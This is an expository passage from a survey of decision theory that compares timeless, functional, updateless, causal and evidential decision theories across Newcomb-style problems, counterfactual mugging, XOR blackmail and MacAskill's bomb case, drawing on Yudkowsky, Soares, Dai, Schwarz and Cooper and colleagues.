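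Altair reports that the approach in Spohn's 2003 paper fails to produce mutual cooperation in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, although Spohn has also proposed a kind of equilibrium meant to make such cooperation rational. Two copies of an agent in separate rooms may form their intentions at the same moment, with neither intention causing the other. A TDT agent can still cooperate if both intentions come from the same computation, which TDT represents as a node in its causal graph. Altair admits that nobody has an algorithm for deciding where such nodes belong or what probabilities to attach to them.

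## When is a prediction the same computation as the choice?

TDT's diagram gives the one-box answer only if it has an arrow from the agent's computation to the predictor's forecast. To use that arrow, the agent has to suppose that a fixed computation has an output other than its actual one, and she has to know which forecasts depend on that output. Both are fairly easy when the predictor runs an exact copy of her, and much harder otherwise.

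### Imagining a choice you won't make

Yudkowsky thinks anyone who applies a definite procedure to a definite problem has to imagine an impossible output, so he doesn't count this against TDT in particular.

He also argues that EDT, CDT and TDT agree about goals and differ only in the probabilities they assign to the results of each option. As the last section explained, experiments can't settle the disagreement, because it concerns choices nobody makes.

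Yudkowsky still sees an advantage in TDT because its predictions hold up when an agent tries something different. Suppose throat abscesses are uncomfortable but not fatal, and each day brings a new risk of getting one. An EDT agent who lacks the CGTA gene avoids gum because she expects chewing to bring the high rate of abscesses seen in gum-chewers. If she chewed for a few months, she would find her rate was low. A CDT agent avoids this mistake, but in Newcomb's problem, as soon as he decides to try one box, he has to switch from predicting that box B is empty to predicting that it is full. Yudkowsky remarks that we don't let physicists switch predictions when someone proposes an unusual experiment. A TDT agent can keep the same predictions in both problems.

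Bob's $100 side bet from the last section shows what can go wrong for a CDT agent who doesn't foresee his own choice. If he thinks box B is 63% likely to be full and the predictor is perfect, his options compare like this:

| Bob's options | Bob's estimate | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $630,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | $631,000 | $1,000 |
| Take both boxes and bet | $631,215 | $900 |

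Bob chooses the option he estimates to be best, but it gives the lowest result. Because he actually chooses it, he can learn from experience that his estimate is wrong. If the box were full 63% of the time, the chance of his finding it empty in five games running would be less than 1%.

The bet is worth making only if the chance of a full box is above 20%. Joyce's Rachel knows she isn't the type to refuse $1,000, so she would turn down the bet. The example therefore counts against agents who ignore what they know about themselves, which a careful causal theorist does not do.

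### What follows from an impossibility?

I know roughly what else would be different if I had missed my train this morning. But there is no accepted rule for working out what else would be different if a mathematical falsehood were true, and in ordinary logic a contradiction implies every statement.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a post based on his referee's report on a paper by Yudkowsky and Soares, Schwarz compares FDT's suppositions with proof by contradiction. To show that there is no largest prime, a mathematician supposes that there is one and derives a contradiction, accepting whatever follows from the supposition, however absurd. If FDT worked the same way, supposing that it recommends two-boxing would imply that box B is empty, but also that box B holds a million dollars and that it holds a round square.

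Soares and Fallenstein use a small example to show how this can cause trouble. They describe a procedure that finds a program's best option by searching for proofs. It starts with the best outcome and looks for an option it can prove would lead there. If it finds none, it moves on to the next-best outcome. Suppose the options are High (worth 3), Med (worth 2), and Low (worth 1), and the program is a single line of code that always outputs Low.

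1. The procedure begins with the payoff of 3 and, let's say, tries Med first.
2. It can prove from the code that the program doesn't output Med.
3. Since a false statement implies anything, it can also prove that if the program outputs Med, the payoff is 3.
4. It therefore names Med as the best option, although Med pays only 2.

If the procedure had tried High first, it would have given the right answer, but only because of the order of the list.

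This particular mistake disappears when the procedure examines itself. If it could prove that it wouldn't choose Med, it would conclude that Med leads to the best outcome and choose Med, contradicting the proof. So the procedure can't find such a proof if arithmetic is consistent. But Soares and Fallenstein don't think this explains what it would mean for a program that always outputs Low to choose High. They ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent too.

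The procedure also has trouble when outcomes depend on chance, because there may be no proof that an option leads to any particular outcome. It could use conditional probabilities instead, but then it would share a problem with EDT. Suppose an agent is almost certain to choose badly and would choose well only if cosmic rays disrupted its hardware. Given that it chooses well, its hardware is probably damaged, so the better option may look worse.

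Schwarz also worries that an agent who supposes a mathematical falsehood will have incoherent probabilities, because she remains certain of the axioms of arithmetic while becoming certain of something they rule out. His other worry is that it is unclear how much else she should change. If she supposes that FDT gives a different answer in this problem, she may not be able to hold its answers in other problems fixed. She might then choose an act here because of the benefits of a different act in another problem.

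The philosopher William MacAskill makes a similar complaint in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). When he tries to imagine the closest world in which 6,288 + 1,048 doesn't equal 7,336, he imagines laws of nature so different that there are no atoms and nothing of value, which doesn't help someone choose between boxes.

Abram Demski replied to MacAskill's critique that researchers have made progress on part of the problem with logical induction, a method that assigns sensible probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has worked out whether they are true. He accepted that this doesn't yet supply the counterfactuals FDT needs. He also argued that CDT must face the same difficulty, because physics is mathematics, but he withdrew the argument after another commenter answered it. We can use the equations that describe a physical system to work out what it would do if its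 state suddenly changed, but FDT has no comparable method for working out what would follow if a computation had a different output.

### Does CDT imagine impossible worlds too?

Yudkowsky defends his view partly by claiming that causal theorists are in a worse position, because they imagine worlds they could already know to be impossible.

Schwarz denies that causal theorists imagine anything impossible. When they ask what would happen if you took one box, they imagine a world in which your decision procedure outputs one-boxing. That world is mathematically possible because you might have had a different procedure from the one the predictor copied.

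TDT holds fixed that Andy and his copy run the same computation but supposes that it has a different output, which is mathematically impossible. CDT holds fixed the mathematics and the copy's choice but supposes that Andy chooses differently, which is possible but contradicts what he knows about himself. If Schwarz is right, Yudkowsky can't say that everyone has to imagine impossible worlds. He can still ask why Andy should plan for a world in which he and his copy choose differently when he is certain that they won't.

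Schwarz also wonders why FDT doesn't have the agent suppose something possible, such as "I am the kind of agent who takes one box here," much as Gloria compares decision-types. This avoids the contradiction, but the agent still has to work out what else would be different, including whether her copy would be that kind of agent too.

Ordinary English doesn't settle the matter in FDT's favor. Schwarz says that if box B is in fact empty, the natural answer to "What would happen if you took only that box?" is that you would get an empty box. He allows a second reading when the predictor is very reliable, on which you would get a million dollars because the predictor would have foreseen your choice.

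### Copies, rough models and nationality

FDT's principle is clearest for exact copies. Levinstein and Soares write in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020) that all instances of a function vary together in the situations an FDT agent imagines. Yudkowsky treats a predictor the same way when its program isn't a copy of Andy's but outputs "one box" exactly when Andy's does, so a single node can represent both programs.

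Rough models are harder to represent. Soares and Fallenstein describe a prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs used earlier, against an opponent who does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. The expected payoffs are:

Cooperate: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6

Defect: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

The agent should therefore cooperate if her computation influences the opponent in this way. With these payoffs, cooperation is better whenever the opponent matches her more than 75% of the time. We know how to draw the diagram here because the opponent's rule refers to the agent. But someone may predict her from an imperfect picture of how she behaves, without referring to her algorithm. Soares and Fallenstein say that nobody has a general account of how supposing a different output should affect such a prediction. The agent may also fail to recognize her own algorithm if someone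 has rewritten it in another programming language.

MacAskill argues that most predictors wouldn't need even a rough model of how you decide. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, a predictor could rely on your nationality alone. She might instead know how you have acted in the past, or have painted box A your favorite color to make it hard to leave behind. None of these methods involves running your algorithm, so MacAskill concludes that FDT recommends two-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem, which motivated the theory.

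Defenders of FDT would mostly take both boxes against the nationality predictor. If she never puts the million in the box for English people and you are English, taking one box gets you nothing. One commenter noted that EDT may agree, because an English one-boxer has no chance of finding the million. This exception to one-boxing is principled, because the payoff depends directly on nationality, so the game isn't decision-determined, and English two-boxers end up $1,000 richer than English one-boxers.

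MacAskill's point is stronger if you don't know how the predictor makes her forecasts, only that she is usually right. Even then, by the calculation in the last section, TDT recommends taking only one box if there is more than a 0.1% chance that her forecast tracks your computation. You would need unusually good evidence about her methods to be sure the chance was lower.

Demski suggested that even shared nationality might weakly link people's choices. Suppose you are Scottish, and a fairy tale that 10% of Scots read as children helps explain how you choose. If you chose differently, perhaps those 10% would too, but that might not be enough to change a forecast about Scots in general.

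Past behavior could provide a stronger link between the prediction and your choice. If you have played the same game before and reasoned in the same way, your earlier choices came from something close to the computation you are running now. But you have different memories now, and perhaps different reasons. TDT has no rule for how large these differences can be before your earlier choices count as the output of a different computation.

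### Small changes in the predictor

MacAskill also objects that FDT makes too much depend on small physical differences. Suppose a brain lesion tends to make people take one box and also tends, by a separate route, to put money in box B. FDT treats this like the gum case and recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose the lesion affects the money only because someone examines your brain and fills the box if she sees the lesion will make you take one box. She seems to be a predictor, so MacAskill expects FDT's defenders to recommend one-boxing. He doesn't see why adding a person to the causal chain should change the recommendation.

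He then imagines a series of cases in which this person understands less and less about what she is doing. In another series, the lesion becomes more complicated until it works like a predictor. Somewhere along each series, a tiny change would switch FDT's recommendation.

A commenter who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute denied that adding the person should change anything. The lesion comes before your decision in both versions and doesn't depend on what your computation outputs, so on this view you should take both boxes either way. The same commenter and others pointed out that gradual changes often lead to sudden switches in what we should do. For example, if your hotel's price gradually rises while another's stays the same, at some point you should change hotels.

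The hotel example answers only part of the objection. When you switch hotels, the two are about equally good, so the choice hardly matters. The same is true in Newcomb's problem if q, the probability that the forecast tracks your computation, rises gradually through the series, because you switch at q = 0.001, where the two choices are equally good. But if each predictor either runs your computation or doesn't, and you know which, q jumps from 0 to 1. One tiny physical change then takes one-boxing from $1,000 worse to $999,000 better. To avoid this, FDT needs a kind of dependence that comes in degrees, and no one has worked out how to measure it for rough models.

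### Which algorithm is a calculator running?

MacAskill's deeper objection is that no fact settles whether two physical systems are running the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that is identical to ours except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means the same thing in both countries, the foreign calculator gives the negative of the right answer. But if people there write a minus sign in front of positive numbers instead of negative ones, the two calculators are running the same algorithm.

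MacAskill thinks there are only two physical processes and our ways of interpreting them. If so, whether the predictor ran your algorithm depends on how we interpret her simulation, and FDT's advice changes with the interpretation.

One commenter replied that the two algorithms have the same structure, which is all that matters here. If you say "one box" and your simulation says "une boîte," you have made the same choice for the purposes of the game. Similarly, if one of the calculators in Mongolia and on Neptune always showed the opposite sign, you could still infer the other's display from it, whatever the sign meant.

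This answers the worry about labels, but MacAskill has another. On many accounts of computation, a physical system carries out a computation if we can match its states to the computation's steps. With enough freedom in how we match them, a great many systems qualify. If part of the US economy happened to match your decision procedure, imagining a different output would mean imagining a different economy, and you might decide whether to take one box or both based on the effect on the economy.

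Demski agreed that a satisfactory account has to exclude matches like this and that finding such an account is a big challenge, but he thinks we need one anyway. If a creature's suffering depends on which computations its brain carries out, for example, there must be some fact about which ones those are. He also suggested that logical counterfactuals could be subjective, like the probabilities an agent starts with. A TDT agent could then make a decision, but two agents could disagree about what to do in the same game without either making a mistake.

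Schwarz offers a case that depends on whether a father's choice and his son's count as the same computation. A man is deciding whether to have children, and he knows that having them would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father followed FDT and faced the same choice. If FDT recommended not having children, the man probably wouldn't exist, and he would rather be miserable than never have existed. So FDT recommends having children. A man who follows CDT stays childless and has a much better life.

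A commenter objected that the story leads to a regress, because the father must have accepted misery for the same reason, and so must the grandfather. The commenter argued that the story would be inconsistent if they were all certain to choose alike, and that if they were only likely to, following FDT would make the man more likely to exist. Schwarz answered that he meant the uncertain version, and that he couldn't see any meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better in it. The example requires the man to set aside his knowledge that he already exists. It also requires his choice and his father's to come from the same computation, which a defender could deny for most real fathers and sons. But the defender would need a principled way to deny it here while still counting a predictor's rough model as the same computation.

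Schwarz thinks there is an easier way to design agents who cooperate with their copies. Suppose two prisoners who are copies of each other each serve one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten years. A CDT agent who cares as much about her copy's sentence as about her own will compare total years. If her copy stays silent, the total is two years if she stays silent and ten if she confesses. If her copy confesses, the total is ten either way. Silence is therefore never worse and sometimes better, and she doesn't need logical counterfactuals to see this. But Schwarz acknowledges that caring about others wouldn't make her take only one box in Newcomb's problem.

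### What if you are the simulation?

A CDT agent might take one box for another reason. Suppose the predictor simulates you so accurately that the simulated person can't tell she is in a simulation. When you see the boxes, you can't be sure which of the two you are. Taking only box B *causes* the predictor to fill the real box if you are the simulation, but costs you $1,000 if you are the real person.

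Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, calculate that if you think these are equally likely, one-boxing is better by

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

One-boxing is better if the chance that you are the simulation is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. This argument doesn't require you to imagine a computation giving the wrong output. Cooper and colleagues explain that here you influence either the prediction or your own physical choice, whereas in Yudkowsky's theory you influence both at once.

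The argument assumes that a simulated person would care how much money the real one gets. A commenter on MacAskill's critique, discussing a case with a bomb, pointed out that a purely selfish person might not. If she is a simulation, she will stop existing as soon as she chooses, so her choice can't benefit her. She may as well choose as if she were real, which in Newcomb's problem means taking both boxes.

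The predictor might also predict your choice without simulating you. Cooper and colleagues suggest that if a prediction is sure to match your action, perhaps you should still treat it as a copy of yourself. If the prediction is just a psychologist's hunch, a causal theorist could reasonably doubt that she might be that prediction.

If the predictor makes mistakes, you also have to decide how likely you are to be the simulation. Suppose she tosses a fair coin. On heads, she fills box B with 50% probability, whatever you would do. On tails, she simulates you and fills it only if the simulation takes one box. Her forecasts are then right 75% of the time. You choose once if the coin lands heads, but twice if it lands tails, once in the simulation and once in reality.

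Philosophers disagree about such cases, as they do about Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle in which a coin toss determines how often someone wakes up without remembering earlier awakenings. "Halfers" say that heads is still 50% likely, which leaves a 25% chance that you are the simulation. "Thirders" give equal weight to each of the three situations you might be in, so they put that chance at one third. With the usual prize, both views favor one-boxing. With a prize of $2,500 in box B, they disagree:

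| Prize in box B | Advantage of one-boxing, judged in advance | CDT with halfing | CDT with thirding |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | $499,000 | $249,250 | $332,667 |
| $2,500 | $250 | −$125 | $167 |

The thirder's figure is always two thirds of the figure judged in advance, so a thirder who follows CDT makes the choice that looked best beforehand. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1997 that, more generally, if other parts of the world depend on your policy only through exact copies of you, the best policy judged in advance is always one that CDT with thirding *allows*. That is, if you expect to follow the policy, no other act looks better than the ones it recommends.

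Cooper and colleagues extend this result to less direct kinds of dependence. In one example, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin, Theodora, who has to choose twice. A drug stops Theodora from remembering her first choice, and she counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both twins cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she expects Theodora to cooperate on each occasion with probability

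F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Dorothea can explain this pattern by imagining that Theodora runs three simulations of her before each choice. Theodora does what most of them do with probability 5/6, and the opposite with probability 1/6. There are then six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea thinks she is probably simulated, with a probability of 6/7. CDT allows three policies:

| Dorothea's chance of cooperating | Expected payoff, judged in advance |
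|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| About 0.36 | 1.68 |
| About 0.88 | 2.19 |

The last is the best possible policy, and the second is the worst. Under the simulation argument, CDT agents may therefore follow the best policy, but they are not always required to.

Simulations can reproduce a pattern of dependence exactly only if it is a polynomial that can be written without negative coefficients. If the pattern is continuous, simulations can approximate it as closely as you like, and some of the policies that CDT allows in the approximations approach the best ones. If the pattern also has a derivative, Cooper and colleagues provide a generalized form of thirding under which CDT allows every best policy.

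The approach can fail if the dependence has sudden jumps. Cooper and colleagues prove that in at least one such problem, CDT rules out the best policy under every theory of who you might be that meets two conditions. The first is that you give some probability to being each exact copy of yourself that might exist, and think that choosing an act makes that copy more likely to perform it. The second is that you give no probability to being in a situation that can't arise. Nozick's original predictor creates such a jump, because it leaves box B empty if it expects you to randomize at all. The theorem doesn't show that the approach fails for his predictor, but the positive results don't cover it either.

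Cooper and colleagues also start from a description of how everything else depends on the agent's policy, and they judge policies by an evidential standard. Their method therefore doesn't need logical counterfactuals, but it doesn't explain why a forecast should count as depending on your choice when a gene doesn't. The case for both taking one box and chewing the gum still needs that explanation.

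## Keeping to the policy after seeing the evidence

In Newcomb's problem, the agent chooses without knowing what is in box B. Gibbard and Harper described a version in which she opens box B and sees whether it holds the million before deciding whether to take the thousand dollars as well.

In Gibbard and Harper's story, a million people have played. Most found box B empty and took the thousand. One percent, or 10,000 people, found the million, and only 100 of these also took the thousand. The other 9,900 left it behind, explaining that they wouldn't be millionaires if they were the sort of people who took it. Gibbard and Harper considered these 9,900 irrational under both EDT and CDT. An evidential theorist who asks why two-boxers aren't rich therefore has to answer the same question here.

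### A million in plain sight

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar problem, which they credit to Gary Drescher. Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor is right 99% of the time. She fills box B if she predicts that the agent will leave box A behind after seeing that both boxes are full.

Once the agent sees the million, taking both boxes gets her $1,001,000 and taking only box B gets her $1,000,000. CDT and EDT both recommend taking both. Because the agent already knows what is in box B, her choice is no longer evidence about it. The predictor can foresee all this, so agents who follow either theory usually find box B empty. If everyone takes both boxes when box B is empty, the two policies compare like this:

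| Policy on seeing the million | Chance that box B is full | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the thousand | 99% | $990,010 |
| Take the thousand too | 1% | $11,000 |

An EDT agent would therefore pay to avoid learning something true. If she could put on a blindfold before the forecast, and the predictor then forecast her blind choice, she would face the ordinary problem, where she averages $990,000. She would pay up to $979,000 for the blindfold.

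Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this problem is Parfit's hitchhiker with boxes, since the million stands for the rescue and the thousand for the payment. They put little trust in the intuitions of people who would pay the driver but take both boxes. A causal theorist can avoid that inconsistency by refusing to pay the driver too.

In July 2009, Yudkowsky described another version from Drescher's book *Good and Real*, in which the predictor is stricter. She fills box B only if she predicts that you will take it alone whether it looks full *or empty*, and she makes mistakes 1% of the time. You now have four policies to choose from:

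| If box B is full | If box B is empty | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | Take only box B | $990,000 |
| Take only box B | Take both | $10,990 |
| Take both | Take only box B | $10,010 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |

The best policy requires you to leave with only an empty box in the rare cases when the predictor is wrong about you. The table also shows why it can matter whether you choose a whole policy or one response at a time. Suppose you expect to take both boxes whatever you see. If you change only your response to a full box, your average falls from $11,000 to $10,990. If you change only your response to an empty one, it falls to $10,010. You would have to change both responses together to reach $990,000.

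### What TDT advises

In Yudkowsky's first statement of TDT, the agent chooses the output of the computation she is currently carrying out, given what she knows now. The formula in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* evaluates each output given the "rest of universe," which presumably includes what she has observed.

When the agent can see inside both boxes, she can apply this formula in two ways. If she holds the visible million fixed while she imagines her computation outputting "take both," she expects $1,001,000 and takes both. But the million is there because of a forecast that depends on her computation. If she lets everything that depends on the computation vary, including what she sees, then the box would probably be empty if her computation output "take both," so she leaves the thousand.

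Yudkowsky seems to have intended the second reading. He claimed in 2009 that TDT solves Parfit's hitchhiker problem, but on the first reading, a passenger who has reached the city wouldn't pay, because she already knows that the driver rescued her.

Even the second reading doesn't help if the agent has observed something her computation doesn't influence, such as the result of a coin toss.

### Counterfactual mugging

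*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) imagines an encounter with Omega, a being who predicts people perfectly and never lies. Omega has tossed a fair coin. It came up tails, so he asks you for $100. If it had come up heads, he would have given you $10,000, but only if he predicted that you would pay on tails. You will never see Omega again, and nothing else depends on your answer.

Before the toss, you would want to be someone who pays:

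0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

If you had known about the game beforehand, you could have signed a contract to give someone else $1,000 unless you paid Omega. But you first hear of the game after the coin has landed tails. Paying now costs you $100, and Omega would have given you the $10,000 only if the coin had landed heads.

Yudkowsky considered a version with larger sums and thought paying was the only reflectively consistent answer. An agent who expects to face many such games will rewrite herself to pay in them. But he admitted, "I don't have a general theory which replies 'Yes.'" By the time Omega asks for the money, the agent knows which way the coin landed, and TDT gives her no way to decide as if she didn't.

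This is awkward for TDT because the standard Yudkowsky used against CDT in his 2010 paper applies here too. Omega predicts undecided people as well as decided ones, so payers do no better by deciding early. An agent who would bind herself to pay before the toss but refuses afterwards is therefore dynamically inconsistent by Yudkowsky's standard.

One commenter on Nesov's post tried to make paying look more ordinary. Suppose a lottery company comes to your house while you are out. Only two tickets remain, at $100 each, and one of them wins $10,000. Your neighbor Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Most of us would pay Bob back, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But Bob spent $100 and will still be your neighbor, whereas Omega has spent nothing and is about to disappear.

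Another commenter argued that if you want to be the sort of person who does something in a given situation, you had better do it when the situation arises. This is the Inheritance Principle again, and a defender of paying needs the narrower version, which covers only acts that others foresee. Omega does foresee the payment, but the person who pays gets nothing in return, whereas someone who leaves the thousand in Newcomb's problem usually gets a million.

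A symmetrical version of the game removes this difference. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives you $10,000 if you would also have paid had it landed the other way. People who would pay in both cases always gain $9,900, and people who always refuse get nothing. This is a good reason to care what you would have done if the coin had landed differently. It is weaker evidence that you should pay in Nesov's game, because payers in the symmetrical game get their money back in the actual world. A TDT agent might pay in the symmetrical game and refuse in Nesov's if she thinks the two cases in the symmetrical game are so alike that a single computation determines her choice in both.

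### Updateless decision theory

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) proposed a decision theory under which an agent pays Omega. The agent is an AI whose decision algorithm, S, receives a string X containing all the AI's memories and sensory data and returns an output Y. The AI represents the world as a program that runs S somewhere inside it. If it is unsure what the world is like, it considers several such programs and gives each a weight. To choose Y, it works out how each program would run if S returned Y on input X, and picks the output with the best weighted result.

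An ordinary agent who learns that the coin landed tails sets the probability of heads to zero. Dai's agent keeps its original probabilities and considers every possible world that its answer affects. Most worlds don't affect its choice, because nothing in them depends on what S returns for this input. The heads world still matters, because in that world Omega predicts what S would return on tails.

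Dai gives the AI $100 to start with, which leads to these balances:

| Output on tails | Balance if tails | Balance if heads | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

Paying comes out $4,950 ahead, as it did before the toss. People came to call this approach updateless decision theory (UDT).

Despite its name, an updateless agent still uses evidence. In another of Dai's examples, balls are drawn without replacement from an urn holding five red and five white. Before each draw, the AI gives the probability that the ball will be red, and a logarithmic rule scores its answers. The best policy is to answer 5/10 at first, 4/9 after one red ball, and 3/8 after two, which are the same answers ordinary updating gives. UDT departs from ordinary updating only if a response to one observation affects what happens in worlds where the agent observes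 something else.

Dai left two large problems open. The AI needs a way to form sensible beliefs about what follows from an output it hasn't yet computed, which is the old difficulty with logical counterfactuals. Someone also has to translate the AI's goals for the physical world into preferences about programs.

The first version of UDT chose an output for the input it had received, so it could still get stuck in Drescher's strict problem, where one answer is worth changing only if the other changes too. In 2010 Dai revised it so that the agent picks a complete mapping from inputs to outputs and then gives the output that the mapping assigns to the input it received.

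### From TDT to FDT

In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky remarked that Nesov and Dai might have solved one of TDT's open problems. He and Soares later built a similar solution into functional decision theory. An FDT agent's decision is the output of a function, and her observations are among its inputs. If E(V) is the expected value, x is what she has observed, and "do" means setting a node in the diagram by hand, then CDT and FDT have her choose the act *a* that maximizes:

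CDT: E(V | do(act = *a*), observation = x)

FDT: E(V | do(output on x = *a*))

A CDT agent uses the observation to revise her probabilities, while an FDT agent uses it to pick which node to set. In the mugging, an FDT agent who hears "tails" sets the node for her answer to tails, but she still assigns heads a probability of one half in her model. Paying is worth $4,950 in that model, so she pays. Yudkowsky and Soares say they would rather have the agent compare whole policies, as Dai's revised theory does, though this makes no difference in the problems they discuss.

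Refusing to revise the model can also save you money in the case you actually face. In XOR Blackmail, you hear a rumor that your house has termites, and the damage would cost you $1,000,000 if the rumor were true. A predictor who never lies or errs finds out whether it is. He writes to you only if either you have no termites and will pay him $1,000 on reading the letter, or you have termites and won't pay.

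Suppose you get the letter. If you pay, you can be certain that you have no termites, so an EDT agent pays. The tickle defense doesn't help her, because she pays even if she knows herself perfectly. But paying doesn't remove any termites. If p is the chance of an infestation, the two policies cost, on average:

Pay: p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000

Refuse: p × $1,000,000

An EDT agent who kept to the policy she preferred before the letter arrived would refuse and avoid the second term. CDT agents also refuse, so a causal theorist can agree that EDT goes wrong here without accepting any theory about policies.

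### Two theories without abstract computations

In Meacham's cohesive decision theory, an agent who has seen the evidence also keeps to the plan she would have bound herself to at the beginning of her life. Like a TDT agent, she needs no device to hold her to it. Unlike TDT, Meacham's theory adds no node for an abstract computation. It comes in causal and evidential versions, and the causal version still can't treat her plan as affecting a forecast made before she was born.

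Barnett's Oxford thesis, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, develops policy-based causal decision theory (PCDT). Barnett agrees with causal theorists that an agent should consider only what she causes, and with Yudkowsky that CDT gives the wrong advice when someone predicts or simulates her. PCDT therefore adds the agent's policy to the causal diagram as a separate node, so that the policy can affect both her act and other people's predictions of it.

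Barnett relies on causes, and so can use Pearl's methods for inferring a causal diagram from evidence. FDT has no comparable method for its logical links. But a cause has to happen at some time, so Barnett needs to explain what a policy is and when it exists. If a policy begins during the agent's life, it can't affect a prediction made before that, whereas TDT's abstract computation is supposed to.

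PCDT agents don't condition on what they observe during their lives. Barnett admits that this is counterintuitive but argues that a theory can't properly account for predictors and simulations without it. It is an advantage when an agent has to give reliable assurances, because she will still honor them after she has received the benefit.

Here is how the theories compare:

| Theory | What the agent compares | What links her to the forecast | In counterfactual mugging |
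|---|---|---|---|
| TDT in 2009 | Outputs, given what she knows | Her abstract computation | Has no rule that tells her to pay |
| UDT and FDT | Responses or policies, without revising the probabilities | Her abstract computation | Pays |
| Cohesive decision theory | Plans, from the start of her life | Causation or evidence, depending on the version | Pays |
| PCDT | Policies, without conditioning on observations | Causation | Pays if her policy affects Omega's prediction |

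### A bomb in the left-hand box

In these examples, the agent gives up a modest sum, but Yudkowsky and Soares accept that she may have to give up much more. In their Mechanical Blackmail problem, refusing to pay is the better policy as long as the blackmailer rarely targets, by mistake, agents who would refuse. An FDT agent who receives the demand knows that he has made one of these rare mistakes. She still refuses and loses $1,000,000, which she could have avoided by paying $1,000.

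MacAskill's critique of FDT contains a more painful case. You face two open boxes and must take one. The left box contains a bomb, and if you take that box you will burn slowly to death. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, long dead, simulated you to find out which box you would take. If she predicted you would take the right box, she put a bomb in the left one. If she predicted you would take the left box, she left it empty. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note explaining that she predicted you would take the right box, so the bomb is in the left one. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your behavior again.

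| | She predicted left, so there is no bomb | She predicted right, so there is a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Take the left box | You live and pay nothing | You burn to death |
| Take the right box | You live and pay $100 | You live and pay $100 |

CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. An FDT agent takes the left box even though she can see the bomb in it. She reasons that if her computation output "left," the predictor's simulation of her would have done the same, and there would almost certainly be no bomb. This reasoning requires the simulated person to read the same note. If dying is as bad as losing L dollars, the policy of taking the left box costs L/10²⁴ dollars on average, while the policy of paying costs $100. Taking the left box is therefore the better policy unless L is more than 10²⁶.

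MacAskill thinks this refutes FDT. He proposes that if you know exactly what each option will bring, you should choose the one with the best outcome. Here you know that one option leads to a horrible death and the other costs a small fee.

Defenders reply that MacAskill considers only the person for whom the policy fails. Out of a trillion trillion people who would take the left box, about one finds a bomb there, and the rest save the $100 that people who would take the right box always pay. Anyone choosing a policy beforehand would accept that risk, much as people accept a tiny risk of a fatal crash to drive to a cheaper shop.

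The comparison is a fair defense of the policy, but a driver who sees a truck coming towards her gets out of the way. The $100 that other people save is no comfort to the person who burns, and in MacAskill's story nobody else is left to benefit from her example.

A defender might say instead that no one could be so sure of the note. If predictors like this err once in a trillion trillion cases, it is much more likely that someone is lying or that you have misunderstood the game. That is true, but the problem also arises with a less reliable predictor. If it errs once in a million cases and your death counts as a $10 million loss, the left-hand policy costs $10 on average, which is less than $100. An FDT agent will take the bomb as long as the error rate is below one in 100,000, and we can imagine trusting a note at those odds.

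The bomb is a strong objection to keeping the policy whatever you see, but not to taking one box when you can't see inside. An EDT agent takes one box in the ordinary problem and avoids the bomb, as does a TDT agent who holds her observations fixed. The drawback of holding them fixed is that she also takes the thousand when she sees the million, and refuses to pay the driver who rescued her. If she lets her observations vary with her computation, she pays the driver but also takes the bomb, because the bomb's presence depends on a forecast of what she does.

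### Which earlier standpoint?

To keep to the policy that looked best beforehand, you need to know which event "beforehand" refers to. In Nesov's game, the obvious answer is the coin toss. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a post from later in 2009, raises the question of where the 0.5 in his calculation comes from. You never faced a 50% chance of being asked for money, because you learned about the coin and its result together.

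The exact figure often doesn't matter. If t is the probability of tails from the earlier standpoint, paying is the better policy when

(1 − t) × $10,000 > t × $100

which is true as long as t is below 100/101, or about 99%. But some standpoints give a higher figure. Suppose that Omega uses the millionth digit of pi instead of a coin and asks for $100 if it is even. If you evaluate policies as someone who hasn't worked out the digit, you should pay. If you evaluate them as someone who knows all of mathematics and the digit is even, the probability of having to pay is 1, so you should refuse.

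Two earlier standpoints can also conflict without any arithmetic. A commenter on Nesov's post invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would have *refused* Omega if they had met him and not No-mega. Imagine a magic box from which one of the two will emerge, with equal probability. Omega comes out, tosses his coin, and gets tails. Your choice looks like this from three standpoints:

| Standpoint | Value of paying Omega on tails | Value of refusing |
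|---|---|---|
| Before the box opens | $2,475 | $5,000 |
| After Omega emerges, before the toss | $4,950 | $0 |
| After the coin lands tails | −$100 | $0 |

From the first standpoint you should refuse, because No-mega might have come out and rewarded you for refusing, but from the second you should pay. In general, the first standpoint favors paying only if the chance of No-mega is below about 33%. A defender could exclude No-mega as unfair because he rewards people for what they would do in somebody else's game, but an agent who adds up results across every world she considers possible has no reason to leave out the unfair ones.

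Several commenters thought we could forget about No-mega once Omega has appeared. That is reasoning from the second standpoint. An agent who never revises the initial weights still counts the worlds with No-mega in them.

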